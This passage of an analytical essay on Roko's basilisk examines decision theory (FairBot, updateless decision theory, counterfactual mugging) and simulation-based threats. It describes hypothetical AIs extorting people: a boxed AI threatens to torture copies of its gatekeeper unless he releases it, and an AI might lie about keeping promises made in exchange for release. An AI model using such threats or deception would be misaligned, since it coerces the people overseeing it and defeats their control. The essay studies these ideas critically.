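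This is a serious attempt to repair the argument, and it uses Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that two very different machines can compute the same function. One difficulty is that Alice learns where the short argument leads but not whether Bob acts on it. We can predict a calculator because we know that its display shows the result of the sum. A Bob who only pretends to follow the argument can go through the same few lines, see that they end in "punish", and then consider what he would gain by not punishing. To distinguish him from a Bob who obeys the argument, Alice has to know that nothing in the parts of his mind she ignored would overrule it.

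Suppose, though, that the short argument does decide the matter. It must then include the condition derived above, which determines whether punishing benefits Bob. That condition depends on facts about Alice. If she would pay out of fear whatever Bob's real policy was, *h*₁ equals *h*₀ and the correct conclusion is to spare her. If such an Alice predicts that she will be punished, she is mistaken, and her mistake gives Bob no reason to punish her.

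The conclusion that Bob will punish Alice follows only if she would pay a Bob who was going to punish her and would be sufficiently less likely to pay one who was not. So Alice cannot use the short argument to predict what Bob will do unless she can already tell these two Bobs apart, and the argument was supposed to make that ability unnecessary.

### How programs can verify each other

Computer programs can sometimes get the information that Alice lacks by reading each other's source code. Game theorists study games in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs before making a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defect. Two copies of this program cooperate,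 and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. But it would also defect over a difference as trivial as one blank space.

Simulation is more flexible. A program can run the other one to find its move, then make the same one. If both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. To avoid this, each can be written to cooperate without running a simulation in, say, a random 5% of cases. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average.

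A program can also look for a proof. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program from a 2014 paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each needs a proof about the other first, and even if their source code is quite different and in different programming languages.

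This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable". Löb's theorem is that if a suitable formal system can prove □*P* → *P*, it can also prove *P* itself. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. From the way the programs work,

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B \qquad\text{and}\qquad B \leftrightarrow \Box A$$

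Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If *P* is provable, then *A* and *B* are each provable. The first program would then have the proof of *B* that it needs, and the second would have the proof of *A*, so both would cooperate and *P* would be true. This reasoning uses only the source code, so the system can carry it out and prove □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P*. If each program searches for long enough, it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so it cooperates. A program that always defects cannot take advantage of FairBot, because there is no proof that such a program cooperates.

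The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, expects that distant civilisations that wanted to make agreements without communicating would use proofs or written arguments. These take much less computation than simulations and do not lead to an endless chain. This weakens Raemon's remark about planet-sized brains, since a short proof might replace an enormous simulation. One anxious reader commented under the post that this made the idea a bit scarier.

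Proofs can also make threats effective. Suppose Bob hands in a program that punishes Alice if she refuses to pay, and Alice hands in one that leaves him the money if and only if it can prove that his program would punish her for refusing. Her program can easily prove this, so she pays. Bob would get 0 instead of 20 if he switched to a program that spared her, and Alice would lose 100 instead of 20 if she switched to one that refused. Neither can do better by changing programs alone, so the threat is part of a program equilibrium, even though Bob's program runs long after Alice has made her choice.

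In another equilibrium, Alice's program refuses whatever it can prove and Bob's program spares her. Neither player gains by switching from these programs either, so being able to read each other's code does not settle which of the two outcomes they reach. (See "Refusing to give in as a policy".)

### What a person can verify

Unlike Alice's program, which could read Bob's code, a person thinking about a future superintelligence has no code to run or prove theorems about. She can easily prove that the AI in Roko's story punishes people, because Roko wrote it that way, but that proof would hold even if every AI ever built were merciful. A proof about how a real AI will behave, however short, has to start from true premises about that AI.

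Imagining the AI does not simulate it either. Newcomb's predictor studies a particular agent, and its guess would have been different if the agent had different habits. The AI that a worried reader imagines does what the reader expects, and it would do the same even if the real AI would behave differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares's page is about an easier problem, which people would still probably fail to solve. In this problem, the AI already exists, is weak enough for humans to shut down, and promises them a good share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Its developers can inspect every number in its memory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the developers still could not tell whether it would keep its promise. The AI might be lying, or mistaken about what it would want later. It could offer the developers tools for reading its mind, but they could not be sure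 the tools worked.

The page compares the developers to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it does not, so the buyer should be more than 80% sure that it runs. Shrewd dealers might sell good cars to mechanics and save the broken ones for customers who cannot tell the difference. A superintelligence might likewise keep its promises only to people who could have predicted that it would. If it later concluded that humans would have released almost any AI that made the same promise, it would gain nothing by keeping its own.

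Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this to discourage people from making deals with AIs, but a threat has the same structure as an AI's promise in such a deal. In both cases, the AI has to give up resources after the humans have made their choice, and it has a reason to do so only if their choice depended on whether it would. Interpretability research, the study of how trained AI systems reach their outputs, may one day let developers check such promises, but it would not help someone decide whether to give in to an AI that nobody has built yet.

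The obstacle is therefore much greater for humans than it would be for AIs dealing with one another. One commenter on Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion, meaning threats that work through prediction instead of communication, probably fails between humans and AIs. However, the commenter is "pretty worried" about what happens once AI exists, because this reason to expect the threats to fail would no longer apply.

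### Whether a tiny dependence would be enough

Another commenter under Raemon's post questions whether the target needs strong knowledge at all. The commenter suggests that the AI might reason that torture makes people slightly more likely to cooperate. If that makes the AI more likely to come into existence, torture could still be worth the resources it uses.

Up to a point, the arithmetic supports this. Let *G* be what the agent gains from compliance and *C* what it costs to punish someone. Punishing pays when

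$$(h_1 - h_0)\,G > (1 - h_1)\,C$$

In the inheritance case *G* is 20 and *C* is 5. If 1% of people would pay a Bob who was going to spare them, then more than 20.8% would have to pay one who was going to punish them. But if he lost only 0.005 by punishing, a rise from 1% to about 1.025% would be enough. A superintelligence with vast resources might lose that little by punishing someone. It might also gain very little from any one person, since most donors could bring its creation forward by a few minutes at best.

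The weak point is the claim that torture increases cooperation. The left side of the inequality measures how much more likely people are to help because the AI really will torture them. Believing that it will may well make some people more likely to help, but if they would have believed the same thing about an AI that was going to spare them, the difference is zero. The AI then loses by punishing, even if *C* is one millionth of *G*.

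A more careful defender could say that the difference is probably not exactly zero. Human decision theorists are working on some of the questions that a future AI would have to answer. If it were rational for such an AI to punish people, the theorists would be slightly more likely to have discovered this, and their readers slightly more likely to be afraid. This would be the right kind of dependence, because the theorists and the AI would be working on the same problem, like the two calculators. But it would be very weak, and it would reflect what an AI does only if that AI answers the general question correctly and acts on the answer.

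The threat could also work against the AI. People who believed that a future AI would punish them might try to stop anyone from building it, and if enough of them did, *h*₁ would be lower than *h*₀. The AI would then do better to spare everyone, even if punishing them used no resources. Roko himself wanted to stop people from building the AI.

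## Updatelessness and punishment after the fact

Bob compared his two policies as if he did not yet know what Alice had done, although he would know by the time he could punish her. A future AI would likewise know what people had done, and it would also know that it already exists, which is what their help was meant to bring about. To have a reason to punish anyone, it would have to judge its policies as if it did not know either fact. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), is an account of why a rational agent might do that.

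### Counterfactual mugging

Dai was partly responding to a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you knew nothing about the game before the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying.

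Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Paying is the better policy as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time. If it is right with probability *r*, whichever policy you have, paying is worth $5,000 × *r* − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *r*).

A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying would not cause anything good. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows how the coin landed and would learn nothing more by paying. Yet both would have accepted the deal before the toss. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this as a case of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's later choices conflict with the ones it would have made for itself in advance. An agent that notices the conflict has a reason to rewrite itself.

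Refusing looks worse in a symmetric version of the puzzle. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900, but someone who considers only the actual toss refuses and gets nothing.

The AI that came into existence without people's help is like the person who sees tails. If it punishes them for not helping, it gives something up in its own world for the sake of possible worlds where people foresaw the punishment and helped.

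### Choosing a policy before looking

Dai treats the agent as an algorithm, *S*, which takes all the agent's memories and observations and returns a decision. The universe is like a program that runs *S*, perhaps in several places, and it may contain other programs that predict what *S* returns. The agent considers how all these programs would run for each decision *S* could return, and chooses the decision whose consequences it likes best.

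For counterfactual mugging, Dai wrote a short program with a branch for each side of the coin. The agent's answer to Omega's request determines whether the agent loses $100 in one branch and affects whether Omega hands over $10,000 in the other. The agent still considers both branches after seeing how the coin landed, so it pays as long as paying makes Omega likely enough to have predicted that it would.

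In Dai's first version, the agent chose its response to one input at a time. He corrected this in February 2010, so that the agent chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* is one way in which everything the agent cares about could turn out, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely the agent thinks that outcome would be if it followed *f*. The agent finds the best policy before it considers any input, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it receives. The probabilities come from its prior, which is what it believes before it has observed anything. An updateless agent can still learn, since a policy may prescribe different acts after different observations. But it does not use those observations to revise its choice of policy.

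*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) separates two ideas in UDT. The agent chooses policies instead of individual acts, and it considers the logical effects of its algorithm's output as well as the physical ones. TDT also considers logical effects, but it doesn't choose policies. The paper traces policy selection back to Gauthier's work of 1994, the year he stopped defending carrying out threats that had failed. So someone can favour choosing policies without thinking that an agent should carry out every threat it would have been useful to make.

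### Whether a TDT agent would punish

Roko based his threat on TDT, which gives it much less support than UDT would. A TDT agent updates on what it has seen, then chooses the output of its computation that would have the best consequences. Suppose that in 2060 an AI finds a record of someone who gave nothing. When it evaluates the output "punish", it holds fixed both the person's refusal and its own existence, because it has already observed them. Punishing would only use up some of the AI's resources, so it spares the person.

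A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent makes the difference clearer. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the value of a choice under three theories as

$$\text{EDT:}\quad E[U \mid D=d,\ Obs=obs]$$

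$$\text{CDT:}\quad E[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d),\ Obs=obs]$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad E[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$$

Here *D* is the agent's act, *Obs* is what it has observed, and *D̃* is its decision rule. The first two formulas include the observation, so an EDT or CDT agent that sees the million knows it is there and takes both boxes. The formula for FDT leaves the observation out, so an FDT agent takes only the second box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless version of CDT would do the same. The choice in this problem therefore depends on whether the agent conditions on what it sees, not on whether it has an unusual view of causation.

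An AI that knows it exists is like someone in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem who can see the million dollars, so a decision theory that conditions on observations gives it no reason to punish anyone.

How TDT applies to cases like these is somewhat unclear. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, TDT's answer to Nesov's puzzle "seems undefined", although Yudkowsky argued for paying if Omega were going to repeat the game. That argument would not help Roko's AI, which comes into existence only once.

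A TDT agent could also have a reason to punish if it might be a simulation that someone is running to predict what it will do. Omega could predict you by running an exact simulation of you, so when it asks for $100, you might be the simulation, whose answer determines whether the real you receives $10,000. An AI in 2060 reading its records of who gave what could rule this out, because no donor in 2010 could have simulated it in such detail.

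Repairing Roko's argument therefore requires making the AI updateless. Roko could have done this, since *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post to 13 August 2009, eleven months before Roko's.

### The existence case

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of coming into existence if Alice refuses to help and a 12% chance if she helps. Existing is worth 1,000 units to it, and punishing her would use up 5.

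| | Chance that the AI exists | Its utility if it exists | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | 12% | 1,000 | 120 |
| Alice refuses and the AI would spare her | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Alice refuses and the AI would punish her | 10% | 995 | 99.5 |

If Alice has refused and the AI exists anyway, it has 1,000 units if it spares her and 995 if it punishes her. An AI that takes her refusal and its own existence as given when it decides will spare her.

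An updateless AI compares the two policies from a standpoint where it does not yet know whether it will exist. If *h*₁ and *h*₀ are again the probabilities that Alice helps an AI that would punish her and one that would spare her, then

$$V(\text{punish}) = 120h_1 + 99.5(1-h_1) = 99.5 + 20.5h_1$$

$$V(\text{spare}) = 120h_0 + 100(1-h_0) = 100 + 20h_0$$

and punishing is the better policy when

$$20.5h_1 > 20h_0 + 0.5$$

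If Alice would never help an AI that was going to spare her, *h*₀ is zero and *h*₁ only has to be above 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. In the inheritance case, it had to be above 20%. In both cases, the AI gains 20 units from Alice's help and loses 5 by punishing her. But here it loses the 5 units only if it comes to exist without her help. That has a 10% chance of happening, so from the prior, the expected loss if she doesn't help is 0.5. The less likely an AI is to exist without help, the less it expects to lose by threatening people.

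An updateless AI still benefits from a policy of punishing Alice only if her choice depends on its real policy. If she cannot tell whether it is bluffing, punishing her has lower expected value than not punishing her even when judged from the AI's prior, though the difference is smaller than when judged after she has chosen.

The example also gives Alice far more influence than any one person is likely to have. To vary this, let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the AI's chances of existing with and without her help, *V* the value it places on existing, and *C* what it loses by punishing her. Punishing is the better policy when

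$$(h_1-h_0)(e_1-e_0)V > (1-h_1)e_0C$$

If Alice's help raised the AI's chance of existing by one in a billion instead of two in a hundred, *h*₁ would have to be above 99.9998%, even with *h*₀ at zero. This threshold would be lower if the punishment used almost no resources.

A benevolent AI would sacrifice more by punishing people, because it cares about its victims. Nesov's commenters soon noticed that a bargain with Omega could involve gruesome acts. One imagined that Omega would have explained how to build a safe AI if the coin had landed heads, but now wanted 15 people murdered. Another answered, "I'd murder 15 people, of course."

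Roko's AI would have to accept a similar bargain. If it regards 100 units of harm to Alice as a loss of 100, *C* becomes 105. With the original two-point increase, *h*₁ must then exceed about 34%. If the harm is a million units, *h*₁ must exceed 99.98%. The extreme tortures in popular versions of the story are therefore hard to attribute to an AI that wants the best for humanity, even if it is updateless.

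### Rewriting oneself after the fact

An AI might start out following CDT and later improve how it makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the limits of this with an agent that knows someone will copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT favours a rewrite that makes it cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both players will get 2. If it can only rewrite itself after the copying, it turns down the same rewrite, because its choice can no longer affect what the copy does.

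A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will adopt the policy with the best causal consequences from *t* onwards. It will do well with anyone who examines it after *t*, but it will still treat predictions made before *t* as beyond its influence.

This can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher already has the agent's original source code and may release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent still has time to rewrite itself to refuse. If it were going to do so, the researcher could work this out from the original code and would not release the virus.

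A CDT agent does not modify itself, because it can no longer affect the researcher's copy of its code. It reasons that if the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, paying will be $50 million cheaper than refusing. It might even spend $49 million to stop someone else from modifying it.

People who decided in 2010 whether to help a future AI were in the researcher's position, except that they had no source code to read. An AI that began with CDT would therefore have no reason to turn itself into an agent that punished them.

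### Agents that are updateless from the start

Soares and Fallenstein regard the failure in retro blackmail as a reason for designers to give an AI a better decision theory from the start, since the AI would not correct this fault by itself. An AI that was updateless from its first moment could refuse such blackmail (see "Refusing to give in as a policy"). The same reasoning could make it willing to punish people for choices they made before it existed. Designers who wanted to protect their AI from extortion might therefore accidentally give it part of the basilisk's motive.

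An AI could also be convinced by the many arguments for TDT and UDT in human writing. But a CDT agent that read about UDT would judge it by what adopting it would cause, and would see reasons to honour future predictions but not past ones. Competition would not necessarily favour UDT either. If a few CDT agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against many UDT agents that cannot tell which kind they are facing, the CDT agents do better because they defect while the UDT agents cooperate.

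A different reason to be updateless comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible universe exists. Dai suggested taking this as the default setting for decision theory, since we cannot rule it out. If the hypothesis is true, the universes in which Alice helped are as real as the one in which she refused. An AI that cared about all of them might give up 5 units in the universe where she refused to gain more in the others, though an AI that cared only about its own universe would have no such reason.

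*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the unusual advice of these theories as "cooperating with your past self". This makes paying Omega seem more natural, because your earlier self would have wanted the deal. It does much less for punishment after the fact, because the AI had no earlier self when Alice made her choice, and so has no earlier plan to carry out.

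Other philosophers object that good luck counts as rationality under this approach. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that people who take only one of two transparent boxes usually get a million dollars, but still considers them irrational for leaving the $1,000 in the other box. By that standard, an AI that knew it existed would be irrational to punish anyone, even if AIs that tend to punish came into existence more often.

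### Whose prior

The existence case assumed a 10% chance that the AI would exist without Alice's help, but nobody actually held that belief. The AI has no beliefs before it exists. If its prior includes the fact that somebody built it, *e*₁ and *e*₀ are both 1, and the left side of the inequality is zero. The AI then gains nothing by punishing Alice, even if she can predict its policy perfectly. It has a motive to punish her only if it reasons as though it didn't know whether it would exist, which was never true of it.

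Roko's benevolent AI needs slightly less than this, since it wants to have existed early. If its prior included its creation but left the date open, it would still have something to gain from help.

Perhaps the AI could use its creator's beliefs instead. A comment under Dai's post proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write down the best response to every possible input, then gives the response listed for the input it received. This rule solves Nesov's puzzle, because a creator who wrote the code before the toss would have wanted the agent to pay.

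Updatelessness would not make an AI punish most of the people in Roko's story, though. Programmers write an AI's final code near the end of a project, when nearly everyone who could have helped has already done so or refused. From the programmers' standpoint, punishing these people could not make the AI exist any sooner. The programmers would also have to want a machine that hurt people merely for declining to give them money.

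The prior can also reverse an updateless agent's decision. Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose your prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so you should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. Once you have met Omega, you know No-mega is not coming, but an updateless agent still uses its original *p*. Two updateless agents with the same goals but different priors could therefore respond to the same events in opposite ways.

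For the basilisk, this means that even if we knew an AI was intelligent, updateless and glad to exist, we could not infer that it would punish us. We would also have to know how its prior weighed all the other agents that people might have been trying to please. (See "Whether the threats of different possible agents cancel".)

### Partial updatelessness

An agent can be updateless about some things and not others. The CDT agent that rewrites itself, for example, ignores what it learns after the rewrite when choosing a policy, but treats everything it learned before the rewrite as settled. Another agent might be updateless about coin tosses but not about mathematics. Suppose Omega used the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asked for money if the digit was odd. Before working out the digit, you would have thought the deal was good. Once you know that the digit is odd, you have to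 decide whether to keep reasoning as if you didn't know.

Complete updatelessness would require an agent to honour deals that looked attractive before it knew any mathematics. It might have to give away everything it owned because Omega would have been generous if 1 + 1 had equalled 3. Few people find this acceptable, so in practice an updateless agent has to treat some of its knowledge as settled, and nobody has found a principled way to decide which knowledge that should be.

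An AI's response to people who refused to help could depend on where it draws this line. Once it exists, it can study the people of 2010 and work out whether any of them could tell a real punisher from a pretender. If it finds that nobody could, and treats that fact as settled, it has no reason to punish anyone.

A more thoroughly updateless AI might well do the same. It can choose a policy of punishing people only if it finds that their choices depended on whether it would really punish them. In worlds where people could tell, this policy influences them as much as punishing everyone who refused would, and it spares the AI from using resources on punishment in other worlds. The AI would leave people alone unless it found strong evidence that they had been able to predict its behavior.

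### Later doubts about updatelessness

Martín Soto, who has worked on formal models of updatelessness, thinks it involves an unavoidable trade-off. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond better to its circumstances, but others may exploit this. Fixing its response in advance makes it harder to exploit, but may leave it stuck with a policy for a world it isn't in. No general rule determines the right balance, because that depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Soto therefore expects updateless agents with different priors to miscoordinate, and suspects that they would do worse on average in complex environments.

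Yudkowsky disagreed that updateless agents have to fear information. In his view, learning something new means reacting to it as one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that these agents can learn, but pointed out that they must still use their prior to decide which information should affect their actions. Soto's point makes it harder to assume that every sufficiently intelligent AI would become updateless, let alone adopt the same policy towards people who had refused to help.

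Dai has also become less confident in UDT, the theory he started. It originally seemed to solve several puzzles at once, but he later listed problems it had raised or left open, and said he was not sure it was even on the right track. For example, nobody has worked out a satisfactory account of logical effects, and it is unclear how humans, who cannot read their own source code, should apply the theory. Some researchers are more optimistic and think its main recommendations will turn out to be right. More recently, Dai has declined to defend UDT as a whole, although he still thinks the possibility of a mathematical multiverse is a powerful reason to want something like it.

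One of the problems on Dai's list is especially awkward for the existence case. UDT evaluates whole worlds, so it has no place for a wish that refers to the agent's own position in a world, such as "I want to survive". An AI with this wish is already alive when it first has it, and the worlds where nobody built it contain no "I" whose survival it could want. To give up resources for the sake of a better chance of having existed, it would need to want something less personal, such as that as many possible worlds as possible contain an AI of its kind. (See "Self-preservation and the wish to have been created".)

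## Threats carried out on copies and in simulations

Even if an AI has a reason to punish the people who refused to help, they may have died by then. In that case it can only punish copies of them, probably in a computer simulation.

Suppose Alice keeps her money and dies before Bob is old enough to punish her. While alive, she might still have worried about what he would do to a copy of her, either because she cared what happened to the copy or because she wondered whether she was the copy, living through a simulated past in a world where the punisher already existed.

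### Caring about the copy

Many philosophers think that people survive through psychological continuity, a chain of memories, intentions and character traits that links an earlier self to a later one. Parfit argued that this continuity is what matters, even when the later person is not the same person as the earlier one. On his view, Alice could fear the torture of a perfect copy much as she would fear being tortured herself next year. Someone who thinks a person is a living body would say that Alice is dead and the copy is a new person.

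On the psychological continuity view, Alice has much less reason to worry about a copy that an AI pieces together from old emails and bank records than about one made from a scan of her brain. The copy's memories have to come from hers, as they would with a scan. An AI working from records would have to invent most of them, and an invented memory doesn't come from hers even if it happens to be accurate.

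The AI could also make two different Alices who fit the records equally well. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this problem in the 1950s. He imagined a man who seems to remember Guy Fawkes's life and whose claims match everything historians know. The man's brother could make the same claims, but they cannot both be Fawkes.

Alice might instead think of the copy as another person and still not want it to suffer. The AI would then be threatening a hostage, and any simulated stranger could serve as one, so the AI would not need to do the difficult work of reconstructing Alice.

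Popular versions of the story multiply the copies to make the threat worse. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, which holds that duplicating a painful experience adds no pain because the number of physical copies is not well defined. If this is right, torturing a million identical Alices is no worse than torturing one. The post describes a tension between this view and the many-worlds interpretation, which Roko relied on for his lottery ticket.

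### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A threat to torture someone's copy can sway even a person who doesn't care about copies, if he can't be sure he isn't the copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The message says that the Force has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless he goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes.

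Elga argues that Dr. Evil cannot dismiss the threat by saying he doesn't care what happens to Dup, because he can no longer be sure he is Dr. Evil. He knows that two people are in exactly his present state of mind and that both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. Only one of them did, and he cannot tell from his memories which one he is.

Elga uses centered worlds to work out how confident Dr. Evil should be that he is Dup. A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked people cannot tell their situations apart. Elga's indifference principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where credence means degree of belief. Under this principle, Dr. Evil should think it 50% likely that he is Dup, and Elga concludes that he should surrender.

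This gives even a CDT agent a reason to comply. Dr. Evil's act cannot change who he is, so CDT treats his identity like the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. Let *c* be what the real Dr. Evil loses by surrendering, *H* the harm of the torture and *n* the number of duplicates. Surrendering costs a duplicate nothing, since his battlestation is a fake. If he gives each of the *n* + 1 possibilities the same credence, then

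$$V_{CDT}(\text{surrender}) = -\frac{c}{n+1}$$

$$V_{CDT}(\text{refuse}) = -\frac{nH}{n+1}$$

and surrendering is better when *nH* is greater than *c*. If Alice were in the same position, with 20 units to lose by paying and 100 by being punished, a single copy would be enough to make her pay.

Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it meant the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could then respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

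### The AI in the box

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong described a thought experiment in which an AI confined to a box makes a similar threat. Its gatekeeper, Dave, can talk to it only through a text terminal and has to decide whether to let it out. The AI tells him that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. The copies will experience the last five minutes exactly as he did, and the AI will torture only those who decide to keep it locked up. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box and not one of the copies.

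With 3 million copies, the inequality implies that Dave should release the AI unless he would lose more than 3 million times as much from releasing it as from being tortured. His loss could be that large if releasing the AI would kill everyone.

But Dave has much less reason than Dr. Evil to believe what he reads. The AI may be lying, and it is hard to see how it could copy his brain after a short typed conversation. It may not have enough computing power to run even one copy. If it hasn't started running copies, he can switch it off. And if he has already refused for good, torturing his copies would only use up computing time.

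Unlike Roko's AI, the Force and the boxed AI exist while their real targets are still deciding what to do, so they can gain something from their threats.

### What the simulator gains

Suppose that an AI in 2060 simulates Alice's life in 2010. It could torture the copy for what the original did. But if Alice suspected that she was this copy, causal decision theory would give her no reason to pay, because paying would not save her. To give her a reason, the AI has to let the copy make the choice again and spare it if it pays.

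The copy's choice comes too late to help the AI, which already exists, and the money the copy gives away is simulated. The AI also learns nothing from the choice, because an exact copy in the same situation will presumably do what Alice did, and the AI already has a record of that.

Alice's doubt therefore gives her a motive to pay without giving the AI a motive to run the simulation. She would have the same doubt even if no AI ever simulated anyone, so it raises *h*₁ and *h*₀ together.

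An updateless AI would face the same problem, and using more copies would increase what it loses by carrying out its threat. Suppose that Bob loses 5 units for each copy he makes and punishes, and that Alice would never pay a Bob who was not going to make any copies. With one copy, *h*₁ still has to be above 20%. With 1,000 copies, he stands to lose 5,000 units to gain 20, so *h*₁ has to be above 99.6%.

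If Alice follows this reasoning, she should think it unlikely that anyone will simulate her in order to punish her. A frightened reader may answer that even a small chance of a great many copies is alarming. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI will run 1,000 copies of her, and a 99% chance that it will run none. There are two ways to work out how likely she is to be a copy:

| Method | Calculation | Chance that she is a copy |
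|---|---|---|
| Keep the 1% fixed and divide it equally among the 1,001 Alices | 0.01 × 1,000/1,001 | about 1% |
| Weight each possible Alice by the probability of her world | (0.01 × 1,000)/(0.99 + 0.01 × 1,001) | about 91% |

Alice should pay if the chance is above 1 in 6, so the two methods give her opposite advice.

Philosophers disagree in the same way about Sleeping Beauty, who is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first waking erased. Some say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Elga says 1/3, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reaches the same answer. It also points out that the indifference principle makes only the two tails wakings equally likely, so getting to 1/3 takes a further assumption. Alice would need a similar assumption to get from 1% to 91%. Even then, she would have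 to consider that other simulators might punish her for paying. (See "Whether the threats of different possible agents cancel".)

### Whether the credences should be equal

Elga tried to prove his principle with a thought experiment in which researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version, only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Elga argued that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still think heads 10% likely. It follows that, in the version where both wake up, Al should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate.

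Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular. Let *a* be the credence that Al would give to being Al if both woke up. On learning that only one of them has woken, his credence in heads should be

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)}$$

If *a* is 90%, the answer is 50%. It stays at 10% only if *a* is 50%, the value Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still find equal credence reasonable when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough. But *Against Self-Location* (2024) warns against drawing serious scientific conclusions from the principle.

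Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, denies that ignorance justifies any exact probability. We have good reason to give each slot on a fair roulette wheel the same probability, but Dr. Evil has no comparable reason to settle on 50%. Weatherson would let him have a range of credences that he is the copy, such as 20% to 80%. This may not help him much, because even at 20% he should surrender if the torture is more than four times as bad as giving up his plans. The range would have to extend almost to zero to leave it unclear whether he should surrender.

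David Builes defends a version of Elga's principle in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. He replies to Weatherson that any particular range of credences looks as arbitrary as an exact number. He also imagines that you and a twin have the same evidence and that one of you will soon be tortured. If you are confident that you are safe, your twin is equally confident of being safe, so you disagree about who will be tortured, which is odd for two people with the same evidence. You would agree if you each thought that both of you were equally likely to be tortured.

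Builes's own version of the principle may not cover Alice, though, because he thinks its scope depends on the nature of time. If only the present exists, Alice in 2010 and a copy of her in 2060 are never both part of reality, so she need not think she is equally likely to be either. This argument does not apply to Dr. Evil, because Dup exists at the same time as he does.

### Copies that do not match

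Elga's principle applies only if the copy cannot tell its situation from the original's, and a copy made from scant records would probably not meet this condition. If the records left just 20 yes-or-no questions about Alice's memories unanswered, they would fit more than a million different people. The AI would have to simulate all of them to be sure of including one with the right memories, so nearly everyone it punished would be someone who had never lived.

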